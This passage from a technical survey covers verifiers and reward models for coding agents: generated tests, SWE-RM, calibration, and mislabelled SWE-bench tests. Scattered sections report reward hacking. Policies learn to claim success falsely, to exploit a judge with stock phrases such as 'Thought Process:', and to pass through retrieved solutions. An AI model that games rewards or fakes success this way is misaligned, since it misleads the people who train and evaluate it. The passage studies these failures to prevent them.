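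The condition is strict because a single wrong patch that passes a test disqualifies it. In the example above, patch A fails three tests, but none of them counts as distinguishing because C passes them all. A larger pool of patches makes the condition harder to meet. Even when no single test is distinguishing, the correct patch may still have the highest total if different wrong patches fail different tests.

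Many of the tests were bad, though. Some passed on the original, buggy code, so they did not reproduce the problem. Others failed even on the correct fix, mostly because the test itself crashed. For example, the testing agent wrote a script for a Django issue that asked for an error message to include the invalid value a user had submitted. Most of the script's cases crashed, and its first case would report the issue as resolved if the code raised no error at all, so a patch that stopped checking the value would pass that case.

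A *toxic* test is one that some wrong patch passes and every correct patch fails, like the "n/a" test above. Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a few problems they made up as much as 10% of the tests. They are more harmful than a test that crashes on every patch, which lowers all the counts equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Newer models write much better tests, but the tests still can't reliably distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran generated tests against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, after removing tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce. A patch had to pass every test in a set to be accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% of the wrong patches and accepted 67% of the correct ones. Even the best model's tests reproduced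 the bug and classified every patch correctly on only 9% of tasks, although this is a very demanding standard because there were an average of 133 patches per task.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for an issue in the Caddy web server, which failed to start when its default setting listed several network addresses. The test failed on the buggy code and passed on the accepted fix, which is the usual sign of a good test. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the benchmark counts as wrong. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the benchmark counts as correct. The issue mentions neither requirement, and the benchmark's own tests can also be wrong.

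These figures would overstate the problem for R2E-Gym's method, which counts passed tests and can tolerate a test that rejects every patch. They do suggest training a better testing agent by also choosing training examples for how well their tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. When Lu and colleagues did this, instead of only checking whether the tests reproduced the bug, a 30-billion-parameter model's tests rejected 64% of wrong patches, up from 59%, and accepted 50% of correct ones, up from 44%, with the same amount of training data.

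A bad test can do harm before selection begins. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that tests an agent writes during a repair can misdirect it if their expectations are wrong.

### Does the reading model trust the agent too much?

Jain and colleagues trained the reading model again with parts of its input missing to find out what it relies on. *Thoughts* here are the comments the agent writes between actions to explain its plans and describe how the work is going.

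| Input | Accuracy | best@26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch and whole trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

They also looked at which passages received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) when the reading model wrongly approved a patch for SymPy, a mathematics library. The top passages were a list of the agent's achievements, including "Successfully reproduced the issue", and a comment that began "Great! The fix works." The researchers conclude that the model can treat an agent's confident tone as a sign of correctness instead of judging the code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which has an agent write criteria for judging patches, raises the same concern about execution-free verifiers.

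The ablation only partly supports this. Whether a patch is correct depends only on the code, but a 14-billion-parameter model cannot reliably judge correctness by reading it, so other evidence is useful. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and also removing its actions and their results lowered it by another 3.8. Most of the trajectory's benefit for selection therefore seems to come from the actions and their results. But some of the thoughts repeat that information, so the 1.4-point drop may understate how much the full model uses them.

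Even in the SymPy case, the agent's confidence had some basis, because its own script had reported success on two examples. That output was also among the passages with high attention. The agent had tested too little, and the model reading the trajectory accepted the result. However, high attention doesn't prove that a passage caused the verdict.

An agent's claim of success gives a verifier weak but useful evidence, as long as the agent makes the claim more often when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Suppose it claims success in 90% of its successful runs and 70% of its failed ones. If a third of all runs succeed, the claim raises the probability of success from 33% to 39%.

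An agent can claim success whether or not it has succeeded. If the verifier's score served as a reward in reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to claim success every time, which would make the claim uninformative. A new agent that claims success more readily could also mislead the verifier without any such training. Relying on the agent's thoughts is therefore reasonable for choosing among one familiar agent's attempts but risky for most other uses. Test results are harder to fake, as long as someone other than the agent chose the tests.

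### DeepSWE

In July 2025, *DeepSWE* applied the same combined score to a stronger agent. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, and the Agentica research team built the agent by training Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. The agent earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed the selected tests and 0 otherwise. The two teams also trained a new reading model on correct and incorrect patches.

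The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, averaged over 16 runs. Selecting by the combined score raised this to 57.9% with eight attempts and only slightly more, 59.0%, with 16. A perfect selector would have reached 71.0% with 16, so the combined score achieved 58% of the possible gain, about the same share as in R2E-Gym.

Two later studies tested parts of this system on other trajectories, with weaker results. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several verifiers separated successes from failures on SWE-bench Verified. The reading model from R2E-Gym had an AUC of 0.64 and the one from DeepSWE had 0.67. GPT-5.4, which was only prompted, reached 0.76, although it may have had the accepted fix to compare against. DeepSWE's reading model gave a score of 0.035 to a correct matplotlib patch that had the same effect as the accepted fix but was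 written differently.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used DeepSWE's two verifiers separately to pick from 32 attempts by other agents:

| Policy | pass@1 | Tests alone | Reading model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 67.6% | 66.2% |

Each verifier added more than ten points on R2E-Gym's own agent. In Shum and colleagues' test, neither adds more than three, and with the stronger policy the reading model does slightly worse than a single attempt. These agents ran in OpenHands, so both the scaffold and the policy were new to the reading model. That difference cannot explain the poor result for the tests, which run on the patch and don't depend on how the agent produced it. Perhaps a stronger agent already catches most of the mistakes that a 32-billion-parameter testing agent checks for. Shum and colleagues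 did not test the combined score, which did far better in R2E-Gym than either verifier alone.

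## SWE-RM: training data, calibration and use as a reward

In that test, the two DeepSWE verifiers were baselines for SWE-RM. Shum and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, trained SWE-RM on about 100,000 trajectories. SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, which raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash by 10.4 points, to 62.0%, and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max by 7.6 points, to 74.6%. The researchers also wanted a verifier that could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and they found early on that a verifier that selects attempts well can still ruin a training run.

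### Equal at selection, unequal as rewards

Two of their early verifiers, A and B, gave almost the same improvement when selecting among attempts:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Result as a reward | Steady improvement | Collapse |

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all the scores. In the method that Shum and colleagues used, called GSPO, the policy makes a group of 16 attempts at the same task. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*:

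advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here is an invented group of four attempts, with the scores of two verifiers, P and Q, as the rewards:

| Attempt | Score from P | Advantage | Score from Q | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
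| 1, success | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| 2, success | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.13 |
| 3, failure | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| 4, failure | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.2 | −0.85 |

Both verifiers pick attempt 1, so they give the same result when used for selection. Training with P reinforces both successes. Training with Q discourages one correct solution and reinforces a wrong one, and Q's advantages for the two successes sum to zero. The policy changes but doesn't, on balance, become more likely to succeed.

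The real verifiers differed less sharply. Shum and colleagues plotted the scores for 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. A mostly scored successes well above failures, while B's scores for the two overlapped.

A and B also differed in their training data, though each was trained on 20,000 trajectories. A's came from several policies and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's all came from Claude Sonnet 4 on a single dataset, with one success for every four failures. The experiment therefore shows that a good selection result doesn't guarantee a usable reward, but not which property of B caused the collapse.

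### How much the training data matters

SWE-RM is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It takes the trajectory and the patch as input, and its score is the same YES/NO ratio that SWE-Gym used.

The researchers collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Qwen3-Coder models to train SWE-RM. The tasks covered about 170 repositories and came from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench (an automated collection of GitHub tasks) and SWE-smith (which inserts bugs into working code). The researchers used tests to label the trajectories. They then removed incomplete trajectories, those with faulty tool calls, and every task that no attempt had solved, because the tests for such tasks are often unfair. Dropping the unsolved tasks presumably also removed some that were just hard. About 100,000 trajectories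 remained.

SWE-RM varied the size of the training set from 500 to 100,000 trajectories. With fewer than about 5,000, choosing from more attempts could lower the success rate, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with mathematics problems. SWE-Gym's verifier was also trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, but its results kept improving up to 16 attempts.

Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and very little after that. Calibration kept improving, though not smoothly:

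| Training trajectories | Calibration error |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.481 |
| 2,000 | 0.158 |
| 5,000 | 0.232 |
| 25,000 | 0.137 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 |

Reward models trained on the larger sets also separated successes from failures more clearly. So the last 75,000 trajectories are hard to justify if the model is only used for selection, but they may be worth including if its scores will be used as rewards or stopping thresholds.

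The ratio of successes to failures had a large effect on calibration and a small one on selection:

| Successes : failures | Flash, calibration error | Flash, best@32 | Max, calibration error | Max, best@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 : 1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
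| 1 : 8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures, which had the best AUC and calibration for both policies. They could not test higher ratios because they did not have enough successful trajectories. The case for 2:1 is weak for selection, because the best result with Max came from 1:4 and no two ratios differ by more than 12 tasks out of 500.

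Much of the calibration error probably arises because the training data has a lower success rate than Max, the reverse of the mismatch with SWE-Gym's balanced data. Max succeeds about two thirds of the time, so a verifier trained on one success for every eight failures will score its attempts too low. A simple correction to the odds would fix this without retraining the verifier.

For the policy comparison, the researchers trained verifiers on attempts by the policy under test, attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or both. The mixture had the highest AUC for both Qwen models. It also gave the best selection result with Flash, at 59.6%, against 58.6% for the policy's own attempts and 58.2% for Claude's. With Max, the mixture was worst, at 70.2% against 71.0% and 70.6% respectively. The selection gaps are at most seven tasks and probably within the noise.

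In the SWE-Gym ablation, a verifier trained on none of the policy's own attempts was almost useless. Here, such a verifier led to at most two fewer solved tasks than one trained only on the policy's own attempts. Perhaps the newer models fail in more similar ways than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small fine-tuned policy did.

The results for source datasets are also mixed. SWE-rebench alone had the highest AUC with both policies and tied for the best selection with Flash. With Max, SWE-Gym plus SWE-smith had the best selection, by one task. Shum and colleagues write that adding sources improves calibration, and the mixture of all three was well calibrated, with errors of 0.067 for Flash and 0.033 for Max. But SWE-rebench plus SWE-smith had the worst calibration of the seven combinations, even though SWE-smith alone was among the best. The stronger reason to use several datasets is that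 no single one supplies enough trajectories.

### Context length and the older verifiers

A verifier can only score a trajectory that fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. An attempt that doesn't fit gets no score, so the system can't select it even if it is correct. This turned out to matter more than anything else in the ablations:

| Context window (tokens) | Trajectories that fit | best@32 |
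| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The policy here appears to be Max, which solves 67.0% of tasks in one attempt. With a 16,000-token window, almost no trajectories fit, so the verifier does not improve on that rate. The last increase, from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, makes room for only about 80 more of the 16,000 trajectories, yet the system solves seven more tasks. The longest trajectories may come mostly from hard tasks, where successes are rare, but some of this gain could be noise.

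The longer window adds fairly little overhead. It needs about twice the GPU memory of a 32,000-token window, and the verifier still produces only one token of output.

Most of the older verifiers had much shorter context windows. The next table compares them with SWE-RM, again with 32 attempts. OpenHands-LM-32B is an older, weaker policy.

| Verifier | Context window | OpenHands-LM-32B | Flash | Max |
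| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (one attempt) | | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 32,000 | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE tests | | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE reading model | 76,000 | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 256,000 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

When three of the four older verifiers chose among Max's attempts, Max solved four to ten fewer tasks than with a single attempt. These gaps are small, so the verifiers were probably close to useless rather than harmful. All four still helped the weaker policy.

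Context length seems to account for most of SWE-RM's lead over SWE-Gym's verifier. With Max, that lead is 9.2 points, but it falls to 2.0 points when SWE-RM has a 32,000-token window and scores 67.4%. SWE-RM leads DeepSWE's reading model, which has a 76,000-token window, by 8.4 points. With a 64,000-token window, SWE-RM still leads that model by 4.4 points, about half as much.

The AUC figures fit this explanation. On Flash's attempts, SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783, yet SWE-RM's selection was 10.8 points better. The older verifier could apparently tell successes from failures about as well, but it could not process most of the candidates. However, a pooled AUC can also hide poor ranking within tasks.

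SWE-RM also had the advantage of being trained on attempts by Flash and Max. Its lead over the best older verifier was 7.4 points for Flash and 7.0 for Max, but 4.2 for OpenHands-LM-32B, whose attempts it was not trained on.

### Training with the combined reward

Tests give the same reward to every patch that passes and the same reward to every patch that fails. To make finer distinctions, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score, s, to the test result:

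- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- −0.5 + s if the agent does not finish

Because s lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch can never receive a higher reward than a passing one. The tests separate passing patches from failing ones, and the verifier ranks attempts within each group, much as in R2E-Gym's combined score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), from Meta, applied a similar idea to mathematics by keeping a reward model's scores within limits set by a rule-based checker, and found that the combination beat either signal alone.

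The verifier's score matters most when every attempt in a group gets the same test result, because with tests alone all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the task. Suppose four attempts all finish and fail the tests, and SWE-RM scores them 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Their advantages are +1.71, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.85, so the policy moves towards the attempt with the highest score. This helps if that attempt was nearly right, or if it was correct and the tests were wrong.

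It is also risky, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores. Scores of 0.07, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 would produce the same advantages. What the policy learns from such a group depends only on the verifier's scores.

The researchers tried four rewards on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had first fine-tuned on agent trajectories. After about 100 training steps, the combined reward brought the policy to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, against 51.8% with tests alone. SWE-RM alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination. Shum and colleagues also evaluated the trained policies on newer issues (SWE-bench Live), on two benchmarks that cover other programming languages, and on general command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench):

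| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to only 15 tasks, and another run could easily have given a different number. But the combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks, so the improvement is probably real. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) found similar-sized gains from a reward that scores trajectories against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Compared with training on test results alone, that reward raised a 4-billion-parameter policy by 2.7 points and a 30-billion-parameter one by 2.4, and both used fewer tokens per issue.

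SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests, which may be the more useful result. The verifier needed tests to label its own training data, but once trained, it could in principle reward attempts at tasks that have no tests. The experiment did not cover this, since all the training tasks had tests. Hu and Chong list the same use as an open question for their own verifier.

### Is calibration really the requirement?

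The poorly calibrated verifier in the last row was trained on 5,000 Claude Sonnet 4 trajectories from SWE-rebench, with two failures for every success. Shum and colleagues report that it was comparable to the others at selection. They used it without tests, so the fair comparison is with SWE-RM alone, and it did 8 to 16 points worse.

Shum and colleagues attribute both this result and the collapse with verifier B to low AUC and poor calibration. The argument about AUC is convincing, because training favours the failed attempt whenever it outscores a successful one at the same task, and a lower AUC usually means more such pairs.

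SWE-RM's argument about calibration is weaker. The paper argues that if scores match real success rates, the average training update will equal the one perfect labels would give, but this doesn't follow. If half of all attempts succeed, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

Poor calibration also doesn't always affect training. Halving every score and adding 0.3 would ruin the calibration but leave the advantages unchanged, because normalizing by the mean and standard deviation cancels the change. In the combined reward, halving the scores would matter because it would give the verifier less weight relative to the tests. Calibration errors do harm training when they are uneven. For example, if the verifier is overconfident only about trajectories that end with a long summary, the policy can raise its reward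 by writing long summaries. The overall calibration error doesn't distinguish this from a harmless shift in all the scores.

Theory about noisy rewards also points away from calibration. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses yes-or-no rewards with random errors, and finds that learning depends on

J = recall − false positive rate.

The policy improves if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. Verifier B was clearly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.669 and a gain from selection. If its errors had been random, training should have been slow but should not have collapsed.

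Collapse is more typical of errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can cause a plateau or a collapse even if they are rare at the start. In one of the studies, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with stock phrases. After training against that judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems, so applying it to coding agents is a guess, though a reasonable one.

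Verifier B and the poorly calibrated verifier were also both trained without trajectories from a Qwen model, then used to reward one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of mismatch matters for general chat models. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with success at picking the best of 16 answers. However, accuracy was a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results, which dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different model from the policy or trained on different prompts.

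So the policy most likely produced kinds of failure that B had never seen, and B scored them too highly. B's low AUC and poor calibration were warning signs. Shum and colleagues did not try a direct test, which would be to correct B's calibration without changing its ranking and then repeat the training run. If the run still collapsed, poor calibration could not be the main cause. It is also unclear why B's AUC was so low, since no single change in their later ablations brought the AUC on Max's attempts below 0.727.

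Even SWE-RM might stop working as a reward in a longer training run. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves. In the team's training data, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. A verifier that learns from test results would tend to give those attempts high scores too. The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests and monitored how the agent reached its patch. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

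## SWE-bench tests as labels and the errors they contain

All the main coding verifiers described so far learned from test results, which often mislabel patches. Depending on the audit, 8% to 26% of passing patches are incorrect. The tests can also reject a correct patch on a quarter or more of the tasks.

### How a pull request becomes a label

SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the test files changed in the original *pull request*, the proposed code change that a project's maintainers reviewed and merged. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, while *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after. A patch must pass both groups to be labelled a success. SWE-Gym takes its tests from pull requests in the same way.

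This procedure confirms that the human fix passes and the unfixed code fails, but it doesn't check any other patch. Developers usually write tests to confirm their own fix, without considering alternatives. The label can therefore be a *false positive*, where a wrong patch passes, or a *false negative*, where a correct patch fails.

One false positive comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic simplification turned off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because SymPy's check for them treated the unsimplified imaginary part of each number as nonzero. The human fix corrected the check, while the CodeStory agent's patch skipped it whenever simplification was off. With the agent's patch, the point (1, 2) works and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved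 Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the error with a test that creates such a point.

A Django task shows the opposite error. The task was to restore the `maxlength` attribute that the login form's username field had lost. The hidden test requires the form to store the limit as the integer 255. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a patch that stores it as the text "255", as Django's own code does elsewhere. The patch produces an identical web page but fails the test.

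### Wrong patches that pass

An early manual check of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent on the original SWE-bench found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed these tests.

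The researchers then used PatchDiff to look for subtler errors. PatchDiff gives a language model the agent's patch and the human fix, and the model writes tests that one should pass and the other should fail. The researchers ran each test 20 times on both versions and discarded those with inconsistent results. The remaining tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix.

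Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, though. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not settle the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the correct behaviour. They estimate from this that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If every unsettled patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also estimated label errors by having GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewing disagreements with the original results by hand. They found weak tests on only 26 of the 500 tasks, and on those tasks 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. They also found that the program that reads the test logs had misread some results, which let 79 wrong patches count as passing.

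In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write subtly broken versions of the human fix that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading submissions. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections are debatable. The new tests were too strict on 53 tasks until the researchers corrected them, and leaving those tasks out lowers the share to 15.2%. In the paper's main example, 25 patches count as wrong because they don't handle a database password that is a number, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention this case. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on how much a fix is expected to cover beyond the reported problem.

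The training sets have had less scrutiny than the benchmarks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, which supplied the labels for some of the first critics and part of the data for SWE-RM. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour the human fix had preserved. Even by that standard, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote these patches, and stronger agents may make fewer such errors.

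### Correct patches that fail

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests enforced specific implementation details. For example, one test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so the tests crash on any patch that uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour outside the issue. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one.

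OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers independently reviewed each one.

Aggarwal and Hu tried a cheaper method. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the issue and the tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. Among tasks classified using earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. To flag a task in SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues also required a working alternative fix that followed the issue but failed the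 tests.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Share with a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 often-failed tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 59.4%, all test or description flaws |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 23%, over-strict tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 in SWE-bench Pro | 35%, over-strict tests |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 in SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers), all flaws |
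| Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 in SWE-Gym | 55%, tests that reject a correct fix |

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if every other task is sound.

An over-strict test can still label most patches correctly, so Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how many patches such tests wrongly reject. They had Claude loosen the tests on flagged tasks, checked that the unfixed code still failed, and reran 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions. With the loosened tests, 61% passed. This figure is an upper limit, because loosening a test lets more patches through even if the original was fair. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

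These errors matter more as agents improve. The top 30 submissions solved 88% of the unflagged tasks on average and 31% of the flagged ones. The average submission therefore failed about 127 tasks, 81 of them flagged, and as many as 44 of the failed patches may be correct. So if a verifier is trained on a strong agent's failures, up to about a third of its negative examples could be mislabelled.

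### Incorrect behaviour and unmergeable code

Maintainers may reject a patch that behaves correctly, perhaps because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the human fixes that the projects had originally merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

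The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much their standards vary. After adjusting for this acceptance rate, METR found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. That share is not the tests' false positive rate, because the maintainers refused some patches for code quality and others for wrong behaviour or breaking other code. Labels based on whether developers kept an agent's code, which OpenHands used for its later critic, can also mix correctness with preference.

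METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's results. The sample is small, a patch has to meet a higher standard to be merged than to resolve an issue, and METR included older models, whose failed patches were probably wrong more often. Still, the disagreement is a reason to treat the estimate of 44 correct patches per submission with caution.

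### Scoring a verifier against wrong labels

Suppose that 100 patches pass the tests and 8 of them are wrong, roughly the rate that Wang and colleagues found by running all the developers' tests. A verifier that rejects exactly those 8 makes no mistakes, but against the test labels its recall is only 92%. Now add 100 patches that fail the tests, 10 of which are correct. A perfect verifier accepts 102 of the 200 patches. Here is how it compares with a verifier that simply reproduces the test results:

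| | Perfect verifier | Verifier that copies the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, by test labels | 92% | 100% |
| False positive rate, by test labels | 10% | 0% |
| Recall, by actual correctness | 100% | 90% |
| False positive rate, by actual correctness | 0% | 8% |

The benchmark would rank the worse verifier first.

Selection among attempts has the same problem. Suppose an agent makes 16 correct attempts at the Django task, but only the 2 that store the limit as an integer pass the hidden tests, while the other 14 store it as text and fail. A verifier that judged correctness perfectly would score all 16 equally, so its pick would pass one time in eight, even though pass@16 is 100%. To do better, it would have to predict the hidden test or have memorized the original fix.

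### What a verifier learns from wrong labels

The effect on training depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Let q be the chance that a patch is correct, given everything the verifier can see. Let a be the share of correct patches that pass the tests and b the share of wrong ones that pass. If the errors are random, a verifier with unlimited data learns the score

aq + b(1 − q).

In the example above, a is 92/102, or 0.90, and b is 8/98, or 0.08. A patch that is certainly correct gets 0.90, one with an even chance of being correct gets 0.49, and one that is certainly wrong gets 0.08. The scores are badly calibrated at the extremes, but they still rank the patches in the right order.

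Real test errors are systematic. A patch that skips SymPy's check passes every time, so b is 1 for patches of that kind and the verifier learns to accept them. The verifier also learns to reject a patch that stores "255" as text, because such a patch always fails and a is therefore 0.

A quirk of one task may not affect how a verifier judges other tasks, but some errors recur. The SWE-ABS researchers examined 100 of the patches that their new tests had rejected and found that 35 handled the main case but missed others. A verifier trained on many such patches labelled as successes could learn to accept incomplete fixes.

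### How well training survives

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of wrong labels by training a policy, so their results apply to verifiers only indirectly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, with three runs per set. In the audited set, they had removed or repaired the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. Each run was then tested on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-bench Pro:

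| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the original labels improved results on SWE-bench Verified, but only by a little over half as much as training on audited tasks. It produced no gain on SWE-bench Pro. The gains from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged across the two, every run trained on audited tasks gained more than every run trained on the original labels.

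In one task from pandas, a data analysis library, the issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature, but the hidden test required the exact wording from the original fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training on these wrong labels therefore rewarded the policy for matching text that it could not have found in the issue.

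For SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues dropped the tasks that a model never solved, a filter that removes many of the worst tests. In the original set, 74% of never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those solved sometimes. But the filter did little for the policy, because a policy learns almost nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The flawed tasks that the policy sometimes solved remained, and they accounted for about a fifth of the groups of attempts that affected training.

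The filter should help a verifier more, because a verifier trained on individual labels learns from every attempt labeled a failure, including correct patches on tasks where no attempt passed the tests. It would still learn from the flawed tasks that the filter misses.

The extra tests in the last row of the table targeted false positives and made no detectable difference. False positives may still do harm, because the new tests caught only about a quarter of them. The benchmarks used for the final scores also accept wrong patches, so those scores could not have shown whether the policy was writing fewer wrong patches.

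### Repairing the labels

Removing bad tasks is the simplest repair. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses the 618 SWE-bench Pro tasks left after removing 113 that public audits had found faulty. Aggarwal and Hu used two models to judge tests by reading them, which cost about 7 cents per task. Zhang and colleagues' full audit, which also ran alternative fixes, cost at least $1.30 per task, but either model's initial reading agreed with the final verdict on more than 90% of tasks.

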